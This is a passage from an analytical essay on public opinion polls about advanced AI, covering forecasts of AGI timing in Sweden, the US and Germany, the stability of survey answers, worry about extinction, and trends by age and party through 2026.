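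The effect is probably small. Guo and colleagues found a difference of d = 0.12 for attitudes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size between any two groups, a researcher would need about 1,100 people in each group, or 5,500 altogether, which is about half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The researcher should ask participants about feelings such as tension and dread as well as "concern", because people can report concern without feeling much, and should check that they noticed whether the experts agreed. A second questionnaire a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasted.

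A further version could test a dispute about definitions, like the one over GPT-6 Astra. One group would read that experts disagree about what a new system can do, and the other would read that experts agree about what it can do but disagree about whether to call it AGI. If both groups reacted the same way, that would be good evidence that people respond to hearing that experts disagree without registering what the disagreement is about.

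## What the public expects of advanced AI, and how firm its views are

Many polls about AI ask only how concerned people are, which doesn't show how likely they think any outcome is. A few ask what people think will happen and when. In recent surveys, most people expect less from AI than experts do and expect it later. It is less clear how many of them had a view before a pollster asked.

### Forecasts in Sweden and the United States

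*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) asked Swedish adults whether AI would lead to each of six developments. Those who said yes then chose a date range. Of the 4,046 randomly sampled people invited between June and October 2024, 1,026 completed the survey.

| Development | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
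| Very large rise in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Very large deterioration of democracy | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 10% | 24% | 66% |
| AI that does every type of job as well as people | 13% | 15% | 72% |

The last row describes a very demanding kind of AGI, since it includes physical work. Most Swedes said it would never happen. Among those who did expect it, the median answer was 11 to 15 years, and only about a fifth chose more than 20 years, although the paper's abstract states that people projected AGI more than 20 years away. An average date would misrepresent both the majority who said "never" and the minority who thought it was fairly close.

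More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected AI that could do every job, which is odd if superintelligence means outperforming people at nearly every intellectual task. Both answers can be consistent, because an AI could outwit a government and still lack the physical skill to cut hair. But respondents may also have pictured a film when asked about superintelligence and their own workplace when asked about jobs. Fors Connolly and colleagues add that asking about jobs may have made people more sceptical, as it seems to have done in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

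The researchers also used latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people with similar patterns of answers, and identified three groups. Nearly all of the optimists, 47% of the sample, expected medical breakthroughs, and few expected any of the harms. Most of the group the researchers call ambivalent, 42% of the sample, also expected medical breakthroughs, but about two-thirds of them also expected mass unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% were sceptics, who expected little from AI, good or bad. More educated people were more likely to be optimists. The number of groups is partly a judgment, since one standard measure of fit was best with three groups and another with four. Still, the ambivalent group suggests that people who expect a lot from AI do not necessarily like it.

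The best evidence on when the US public expects advanced AI comes from the members of the public on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Most of them are unusually engaged participants from earlier research, and the sample is weighted to resemble the country. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026 their median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

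The groups hardly differed about the near future. For the end of 2026, the public's median forecast was a three-hour task and the experts' was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The public's medians imply that the length of task AI can do would double in about eight months, then take ten more years to grow from three hours to eight, which is less than one and a half further doublings. The experts' medians imply a much milder slowdown. Medians from separate questions may not describe any one person's views, and someone could have reasons to expect progress to stall. A simpler explanation is that people answered each question separately and eight hours seemed far off.

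The public also expected AI to matter less by 2040 than experts did. On a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, the public's average rating was 7.25 and the experts' was 8.06.

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, had found similar gaps the year before. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, compared with 10% for the median member of the public. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematics problems that might take a doctoral student days, the median forecasts of AI's score for 2030 were 75% among experts and 50% among the public. The two groups' forecasts overlap a great deal, though. If you picked one expert and one member of the public at random, the expert would give the faster forecast about 58% of the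 time, compared with 50% by chance.

Karger and colleagues likewise found that differences between groups were small compared with differences within them, and that the median member of the public expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. The answer options may have contributed to the second finding, because even the "slow" scenario assumed some progress, which left respondents who expected none without a matching option.

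Many people also rate today's AI quite low. In an Economist poll by YouGov from 29 May to 1 June 2026, 43% of Americans said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% about the same and 17% better. Among adults under 45, 48% called it at least as good as humans, compared with 31% of older adults. These answers depend partly on what news has reached people. In November, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked about problems that the best human mathematicians can't solve. OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem was already public, so anyone who answered "no" had missed that news, whatever they expected of future AI.

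### When the public was ahead of the experts

In a 2018 survey, the American public expected advanced AI sooner than AI researchers had in an earlier survey. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person by various dates. According to *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their report, the median respondent gave a 54% chance by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. When Zhang and Dafoe combined the forecasts in the same way as the earlier survey, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026, compared with 2061 for the researchers.

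Part of that 35-year gap may come from definitions, because the researchers were forecasting machines better than all humans at all tasks. Zhang and Dafoe doubt this because they think the gap is too large for definitions to explain. They also report similar results from a pilot survey that they say used the researchers' definition. But the definition they quote from the pilot is of computers with the intelligence of "an average human being". That is no stricter than the definition in their main survey, so the pilot doesn't rule out the explanation.

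Many respondents may also have had no idea. People often say "50%" when they mean that they don't know. Someone who said "50%" for the first date, then gave higher numbers for the later ones because more time makes any invention likelier, would give answers close to the medians. That person might have given the same three numbers if the first date had been 30 years away. A survey could test this by randomly varying the dates.

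Respondents in the 2018 survey estimated the probability of a very broad milestone, while the 2026 panel estimated the year of a narrow one, so comparing their answers doesn't show that Americans became more cautious about AI between those years.

### Slower forecasts and a gloomier outlook

The public is much less hopeful than experts about AI's effects, even if it expects the technology to do less. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used 2024 Pew Research Center surveys to compare 5,410 American adults with 1,013 people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Only 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. About 64% of the public and 39% of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs.

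AI experts are mostly men, and men are more positive about AI, but that accounts for little of the gap between experts and the public. Among men, 63% of experts and 22% of the public expected a positive effect. Among women, the figures were 36% and 12%.

The size of the gap between experts and the public depends on which members of the public are surveyed. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's effect on the country over 20 years, 57.5% of its experts were positive, almost the same share as among Pew's experts, but 42.0% of its public panel were also positive, more than twice the share in Pew's public sample. Pew used a probability sample, so its figure is the better guide to Americans in general. The Institute's public respondents were more engaged, may know more about AI or like it more, and answered nearly two years later. But they both expected slower AI progress than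 the Institute's experts and were less positive about its effects, so that combination does not result from comparing different surveys.

The German study *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2025) surveyed 119 academic AI experts and about 1,100 members of the public on 71 scenarios. Each person rated 15 scenarios drawn at random. Their ratings included whether they expected AI to bring each one about within ten years. The table shows these expectations as averages, from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen).

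| In ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 87 | 39 |
| improves our health | 69 | 20 |
| raises our standard of living | 44 | 12 |
| creates many jobs | 16 | −31 |
| destroys many jobs | 57 | 46 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |

Across all 71 scenarios, the public expected less to happen than the experts did. The gap was far larger for benefits than for harms, so the public also expected a worse balance between the two. Its rating for better health was 50 points below the experts', while its rating for the destruction of many jobs was only 11 points lower.

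AI can also cause harm without being very capable. An employer can replace a call centre with software that does the job badly, and a student who relies on a chatbot can lose the habit of writing even if the chatbot writes poorly. In June 2026, 43% of Americans thought AI reasons worse than people, and someone who thinks so might dislike its use in hiring or medicine for that reason.

Experts and the public may also be right to expect AI to affect them differently. Among Pew's experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. The spread of AI makes an AI researcher's skills more valuable, but probably not a cashier's. Fors Connolly and colleagues suggest that less educated people in Sweden may likewise doubt that any gains would reach them.

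Brauner and colleagues also suggest that the public differs from experts because it gives more weight to risk. They tested how well each person's average ratings of risk and benefit predicted their overall view of the scenarios, and risk counted for almost twice as much among the public as among experts. However, that result depends on the method. When they compared scenarios instead of people, risk had about the same weight in both groups, but experts gave somewhat more weight to benefits.

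On some questions, experts are as pessimistic as the public or more so. Pew found that 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, experts were slightly more likely than the public to think that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships (68.4% vs. 66.7%).

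### Opinions made up on the spot

Polls about advanced AI assume that people have opinions on it to report. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse cast doubt on this kind of assumption, using a study that had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews on whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Their 1956 answers also predicted their 1960 answers about as well as they predicted their 1958 answers. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the prediction for 1960 should have been worse.

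Converse's explanation was that a minority had fixed opinions and everyone else answered as if tossing a coin. Suppose a share s of people have a fixed view on a yes-or-no question and the rest pick at random. The share who give the same answer twice is then:

s + (1 − s) ÷ 2

If only 20% of people have a real view and the rest choose at random between two answers, 60% will still give the same answer when asked again, whether two or four years later. Converse called the random answers non-attitudes.

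Other researchers thought Philip Converse was too hard on the public. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability in survey answers came from vague questions, which a person with a steady opinion might answer differently on different days. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman later proposed that most people hold several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer based on whichever comes to mind first. Both objections fit AGI well, because the term is vague and the same person may have read about a new cancer drug one week and an AI researcher's resignation the next.

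People even give opinions about things that don't exist. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which the researchers had invented. About a third took a side. When interviewers first asked whether people had an opinion, at most about one in ten did. Those who answer such questions often make a reasonable guess from the name, drawing on how they feel about government in general.

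Survey respondents who have never heard of AGI have to guess when asked about it. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which American adults expected the first AGI in two years, but both "human-level AI" and superintelligence in five. Many specialists use "AGI" and "human-level AI" almost interchangeably. Perhaps "human-level" made people think of human qualities that "artificial general intelligence" did not. Whatever the reason, pollsters could get an earlier date by asking about AGI instead of human-level AI.

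The answer format also affects the results. In the Swedish survey, people could answer that AI would never do every job, and 72% did. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, Americans estimated the probability of something nearly as demanding by 2028, and the median estimate was above 50%. Differences between Swedes and Americans explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it, since the answer format also shifted people's estimates in the AI Impacts polls.

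The share of people who say they have no view depends on whether the survey offers that option. In 2018, 12% of Zhang and Dafoe's respondents said they didn't know whether they supported developing high-level machine intelligence, and 18% didn't know whether it would turn out well. In Pew's survey, between 13% and 26% were unsure how AI would affect particular occupations, and a third were unsure whether AI would help or harm them personally. In the American survey of sentient AI, 38% were not sure whether AI could ever be sentient, and 38% said it could. The Swedish questions had no "don't know" option, and fewer than one in ten people gave no usable answer to each question, so that table almost certainly includes many guesses.

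The public's forecasts can be close to experts' without being well informed. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) cites a survey in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would have subjective experience by 2034 was 25% among AI researchers and 30% among the public. For 2100, the figures were 70% and 60%. There is no agreed test for subjective experience, so both groups may have been unsure.

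The most direct way to test how firm people's views are is to ask them again. The Forecasting Research Institute did this after nine months with its question about AI's impact by 2040, and the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. But a steady average can hide a lot of individual movement in opposite directions. Among participants who answered twice, 15% raised their forecast by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one point. The other 74% stayed within a point, though a point is a large difference on this scale, where it separates credit cards from electricity.

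### Signs of real opinion

Guessing may partly explain why the public seems unimpressed by ordinary uses of AI and alarmed by extreme ones. On the German scale, people who answer at random will average zero. If a fraction f of the public guesses and the rest agree with the experts, the public's average will be (1 − f) times the experts'. With half the public guessing, the public would average 44 for AI as a helper, compared with the experts' 87, and −38 for the destruction of humanity, compared with the experts' −76. The public's actual averages were 39 and −20.

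Guessing can't explain everything in the table, because it pulls an average towards zero but never past it. The experts doubted that AI would escape human control (−24), while the public thought it would (18). The experts expected AI to create many jobs (16), but the public did not (−31). Each scenario had only about 25 expert ratings, so an expert average could easily be off by 25 points, but both gaps are larger than 40 points. A good part of the public seems to disagree with the experts on these two subjects.

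The responses to the two statements about jobs also suggest that people don't just agree with whatever they read. The public rejected the statement that AI would create many jobs but accepted the one that it would destroy many. Americans were similarly selective in the June 2026 YouGov poll, which showed them statements about AI without saying who had made them. While 83% agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI cannot know what love or friendship means, only 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds a superintelligence.

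Different pollsters also get similar answers. YouGov found that 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast in early May 2026, and 65% at the end of the month, when it asked a slightly different question. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports a figure of 64% from an AP-NORC poll in October. Hardly anyone in the YouGov polls thought progress was too slow. Another recurring pattern is hope for science alongside worry about jobs, which appears in Sweden, in Germany and in a September 2026 poll of Americans reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

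Polls can agree that the public is worried about AI but report very different levels of worry. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, more than three times the share who agreed with YouGov's survey statement that everyone would die. The same person could easily be concerned about a possible threat without believing that everyone would die. Reporting either number as "the share of Americans who fear extinction" would be misleading.

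The public's slower forecasts don't seem to come from careless answers. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had been accurate and inaccurate forecasters in other studies, and neither group systematically expected more progress from AI. Brauner and colleagues found that the scenarios the German public thought most likely were mostly the ones experts thought most likely too. The correlation was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match, and random answers could not produce that. Since random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample, people's ranking of possibilities is more trustworthy than any date or percentage they give.

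The German data partly support the idea that people derive all their answers about AI from one general feeling. Members of the public who saw more risk in AI tended to see much less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), though this link was weaker among experts (−0.30). But how much the public expected AI to do was almost unrelated to how much they liked the prospect (0.04). Experts who expected AI to do more also tended to like the prospect more (0.39).

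## What polls show about worry and dread

People can worry about AI in at least three ways. They can say it concerns them when a pollster asks, think about it unprompted (which researchers call salience), or feel anxious, with symptoms such as tension and lost sleep. Most polls about AI measure stated concern, and a few measure something close to salience. Very few ask about feelings, and those that do usually offer a list of words to tick.

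Headlines tend to merge fear of AI with judgments about how likely a disaster is. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported a September 2026 Politico poll of more than 2,000 American adults, in which about two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. That figure measures how likely people think the outcome is, not how frightened they are. A person can consider a disaster fairly likely and still rarely think about it.

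### Concern about human survival

Quinnipiac University Poll reported on 30 September 2026 that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned.

The table compares four poll questions: Quinnipiac's, Politico's, one that YouGov (2025) asks from time to time, and one from a poll of registered voters described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

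| Source | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, in Landymore, September 2026 | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two-thirds "moderate" or higher, including 17% "almost certain" |
| YouGov, June 2025 | Concern about AI causing the end of the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
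| Jain, May–June 2026 | Likelihood that humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |

The polls are up to 15 months apart, but wording probably explains much of the range. Politico's 17% is ambiguous because people who are almost certain that AI *could* destroy humanity may be less certain that it will.

A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out another ambiguity in YouGov's question. Respondents could take "How concerned are you about the possibility" to mean how much the danger worries them given how likely they think it is, or how bad they think the outcome would be. On the second reading, nearly everyone should be very concerned, including people who think the chance is close to zero.

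YouGov has also asked Americans how concerned they are that "a technology" will end the human race, and 41% were concerned. That is about the same as the share concerned about AI, although it should probably be higher, since the question also covers other technologies such as nuclear weapons. People may think of AI whenever a pollster mentions technology and extinction together, or answers to both questions may reflect a general unease about technology.

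Quinnipiac also found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. Those more worried about misuse may still fear extinction, since a government or terrorist group could use AI to kill on an enormous scale. When YouGov interviewed people in the UK about AI and let them answer in their own words, 32% brought up misuse and online harms such as scams, fraud and deepfakes, more than the 26% who brought up ethics, fairness and social impact.

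Other European evidence is similarly mixed. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in several polls were concerned about losing control of AI, including in their own 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% of respondents in that survey were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Brauner and colleagues found that the German public expected AI to escape human control but not to destroy humanity. Many people apparently take losing control of AI to mean something less than extinction.

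### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In March 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. In September, the figures were 53% and 34%. The announcements that AGI had arrived, and Jacob Coxon's warning, both came between the two polls.

The March poll of 1,397 people had a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll's margin was similar, the margin for the change between the two polls is about 4.7 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. A large increase in the share of people who expect harm in their daily lives is therefore unlikely.

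The warnings may still have had an effect. Coxon was talking about extinction, and people can take that seriously without expecting AI to make their daily lives worse. The question also can't detect a change in people who already expected some harm and now expect a great deal. Quinnipiac's March release has no question about human survival, so its polls can't show whether the 73% was an increase.

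The bigger change came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026. The share of people expecting more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%, while the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34% and the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%. These totals don't show how individuals changed their answers, but they suggest that much of the rise came from people who previously had no opinion rather than from optimists changing their minds.

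Few pollsters have repeated the same question about AI over many years, as Our World in Data points out. The longest series here is the Pew Research Center's, and McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) extends it to June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), YouGov's *AI* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provide shorter series.

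| Source | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| McClain and Park | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 52% (2023), 50% (2025), 52% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| YouGov | AI's effects on society will be negative | 34% (December 2024), 47% (June 2025), 46% (April 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
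| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the country will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |

Three of the series became more negative at some point in 2025 or early 2026, and the two with more than one reading in 2026 show no further rise. Pew's series jumped from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT, and has barely moved since. Gallup's 2026 figure is back at its 2023 level, so comparing only the last two years would make the public's pessimism look newer than it is.

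The levels in the table aren't comparable, partly because the polls offered different answer options. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose this. Only 9% said it does more good, while 34% in Quinnipiac's polls expected more good. Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life, which may explain part of the gap. But if half the country thinks the harm and good are about equal, a question without a middle option will make many slight leanings look like firm opinions.

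The Annenberg data include 1,241 people who answered in both waves. Their two answers about AI's impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64, which indicates that many people have a fairly stable view of whether it will be good or bad. The correlation excludes people who said they weren't sure, who may have less of an opinion.

### Age and politics

Pew's steady total hides large movements in opposite directions. The table gives the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited.

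| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 56% | 59% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup similarly found that the share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. In a Fox News poll, more voters under 30 thought AI hurt than helped in every area the poll covered. Expected job losses are one likely reason. McClain and Park report that 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier.

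Surveys give conflicting results on how worried older people are about AI. They are the most concerned age group in Pew's data, but *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found that they were the least likely to see AI as a serious risk to society (44%, compared with 57% of those aged 18 to 25). They were also the least likely to expect a negative impact in the Annenberg survey. Pew's question asks about the balance between concern and excitement, and only 4% of people over 65 were more excited than concerned. Someone who is mildly concerned and not at all excited counts as "more concerned than excited", so a group that is merely unenthusiastic can appear frightened.

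In the Annenberg survey, the share of under-30s who expected a negative impact fell from 53% to 47% during 2026, which also seems to contradict the trend among the young. The fall may well be due to chance, because each wave included only about 220 people of that age, giving a margin of error of roughly 9 points.

Worry about AI has also become more closely tied to politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity, compared with 61% and 44% in the latest figures. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a related reversal in confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans,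 although the national figure hardly changed.

A Republican president took office between the two Rutgers surveys, and people may trust a technology more when their own party is in charge of it, though nobody seems to have tested this. The partisan divide is also far from complete. Eom and colleagues found almost no difference between the parties in how risky people thought AI was for society, and in Politico's poll 60% of Trump voters and 70% of Harris voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

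### Risk to society and risk to oneself

Eom and colleagues surveyed 2,519 Americans in October 2025. They asked separately about AI's risks and benefits to society and to the respondent, and counted those who chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale. YouGov asked a similar pair of questions in spring 2026.

| Answer | Society | Oneself |
|---|---|---|
| High risk (Eom and colleagues) | 48.6% | 24.1% |
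| High benefit (Eom and colleagues) | 25.5% | 25.3% |
| Negative effects (YouGov) | 46% | 28% |
| Positive effects (YouGov) | 31% | 31% |
| AI will have a lot of effect (YouGov) | 61% | 19% |

In both surveys, people were much more likely to expect AI to harm society than to harm them personally, but equally likely to expect benefits for society and for themselves. A belief that AI won't affect them doesn't explain this difference, because people who believed that should expect few personal benefits as well as little personal harm.

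The gap is clearest for jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own jobs obsolete. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said people seem more willing to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

Some of that may be wishful thinking. But if AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right and nine workers in ten would still keep theirs. The results also depend on how a poll defines harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut, which is a broader question than Quinnipiac's. Personal worry is also rising. In April 2025, only 21% of Quinnipiac's employed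 respondents were concerned about their own jobs.

### How much AI is on people's minds

Concern about AI appears much lower in polls that ask voters to name the country's most important issues. In Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% named AI as the most important issue and another 2% as the second most important. In the poll Jain reported, 6% of voters put it in their top two.

In Jain's poll, 27% of the same voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Most of them, 25% of all voters, did not put AI among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who did. So roughly 7% of people who thought extinction was likely considered AI a top issue, only slightly more than the figure of about 5% for everyone else.

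People can care about an issue without ranking it in their top two, so the headline on Jain's results, that these voters "don't care", is too strong. In Puck's poll, only 2% of voters named education, 2% abortion and 4% taxes, though Americans clearly care about all three. Voters who expect extinction may also think it is far off, or doubt that a politician could prevent it. Some people who name the economy may be thinking of AI's effect on their jobs. Still, anyone who really expected AI to kill them within a few years would surely rank it above inflation, so many of the 27% probably hold the belief without much conviction.

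AI also ranked low in the five countries that Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed, where people considered it a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. That survey dates from June 2025 and the two American polls from the summer of 2026, so none of them can show whether the events of September made AI more salient.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why some risks alarm people out of all proportion to the deaths they cause. He and his colleagues had people rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on traits such as whether exposure is voluntary and how well scientists understand the danger. Two dimensions explained most of the differences between hazards. A hazard scores high on *dread* if it seems catastrophic, uncontrollable, fatal and imposed on people who gain little from it. It scores high on *unfamiliarity*,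 which Slovic called "unknown risk", if it seems new, hard to observe, slow to reveal its effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both and bicycles low on both. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier people judged it and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

Superintelligence would seem to score high on almost all of these traits. None of the polls described here had people rate AI on Slovic's scales, but a few of their questions are similar. Eom and colleagues found that 69.5% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful outcomes, and 59.4% agreed that it would cross boundaries it shouldn't. On control, 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". According to CBS News, most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

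However, most Americans are now familiar with AI. In the Annenberg survey of summer 2026, 79% had used it in the past month. If unfamiliarity makes people fear AI, heavy users should be the least worried. In one respect they are, since only 29% of them expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of non-users. But this may be because people who dislike AI avoid it.

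Other results point the opposite way. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything. Gallup found that self-reported knowledge of AI rose between 2024 and 2026, but opinions of it did not improve. Of all age groups in the Annenberg survey, adults under 30 had heard the most about AI and were the most pessimistic.

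In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they judged only 49% of 12 statements about AI correctly, compared with 48% for the public as a whole. Even so, these results make it hard to argue that people fear AI mainly because it is unfamiliar. The results don't settle whether people fear AGI for that reason, because nobody can become familiar with AGI the way people have with chatbots.

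### Dangers that people can and can't picture

A future that is hard to picture could be more frightening because people can imagine the worst. Eom and colleagues' data offer some support, since more people expected AI to have harmful unintended outcomes (69.5%) than valuable unintended ones (51.7%). But the word "unintended" may itself sound negative, because people rarely use it to describe good luck.

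Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people discount what they can't imagine. Their argument rests partly on the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People can more easily picture a neighbour losing her job or a child confiding in a chatbot than an AI takeover. The researchers cite internet search data as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the Center for AI Safety's statement and other prominent warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI.

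Trippenbach and his co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and their paper argues for a campaign built around everyday harms. They therefore have a reason to find out what worries people, but also to interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of their strategy. The search data are ambiguous because someone who is afraid of AI has little reason to search for "AI extinction", and a surge after a news story may reflect curiosity more than worry. Their message test, in which jobs came first and existential risk last, didn't measure worry either.

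The Annenberg survey provides better evidence that concrete problems move opinion. Between early spring and summer 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. The rise was just as large among people who answered both times, so a change in the sample doesn't explain it. People can see a data centre from the road and may notice its effects on their electricity bills. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs as a reason and 64% cited water use. But people who oppose data centres for these reasons may have no opinion about AGI.

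The dangers people associate with extinction also tend to have precedents. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Americans could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. That fits the argument of Trippenbach and colleagues. But precedents are also a sensible reason to take a danger seriously, so people may be weighing the evidence as well as relying on whatever comes to mind.

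Many people can picture an AI catastrophe, since hundreds of millions have seen one in *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Trippenbach and colleagues think such films help audiences understand the danger but leave them thinking of it as fiction.

The two arguments are easier to reconcile if worry can mean either the concern people report when asked or how often they think about the danger. When a pollster describes a threat to human survival, most people say it concerns them, but nothing in their daily lives reminds them of it afterwards. The difficulty of picturing AGI may therefore reduce how often people think about the danger more than it reduces the concern they report. That would explain how 73% can be concerned about human survival when only about 5% of voters name AI as a top issue.

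If so, a visible disaster could change opinion quickly. In a discussion of the poll with Jain, Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggested that a crisis might make AI salient. Jain compared this to abortion in the United States, where polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans in 2022. The comparison is only suggestive, because the end of *Roe* changed the law in many states almost at once, while an AI accident might be ambiguous and far away.

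### Anxiety as a feeling

A few surveys ask about emotions. In spring 2026, YouGov asked Americans to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. The most common choice was "cautious" (54%), followed by "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%). Only 23% ticked "scared", the same as "hopeful", and 14% ticked "overwhelmed". About ten days earlier, 80% of Quinnipiac's respondents had said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Evidently, many people who say they are somewhat concerned when asked directly don't pick "concerned" from a list that also includes "cautious".

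In the Rutgers survey, half of Americans said they were worried about AI. The share who were angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in summer 2026. Unlike anxiety, anger usually involves blaming someone. The leaders of AI companies are among the possible targets, and in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in them. The Rutgers sample came from an opt-in panel, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentages.

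These feelings don't seem to keep people away from AI. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about it, almost the same share as in the whole population. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of Americans agreed that products and services using AI made them nervous, and 63% expected to use AI tools more. The nervousness might be mild. People might also have little choice, since 31% of employed people in the Rutgers survey said their job required them to use AI.

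The GAD-7, a questionnaire doctors use to screen for anxiety disorders, asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of seven problems, such as being unable to stop worrying. By contrast, ticking "scared" in a poll doesn't show how often the fear occurs or whether it disturbs someone's sleep.

Other scales measure anxiety about AI in particular. One, by the Taiwanese researchers Yu-Yin Wang and Yi-Shun Wang, covers learning to use AI, losing work to it, its misuse or malfunction, and humanlike machines. An employee who dreads a training course on AI could therefore score fairly high without having heard of AGI.

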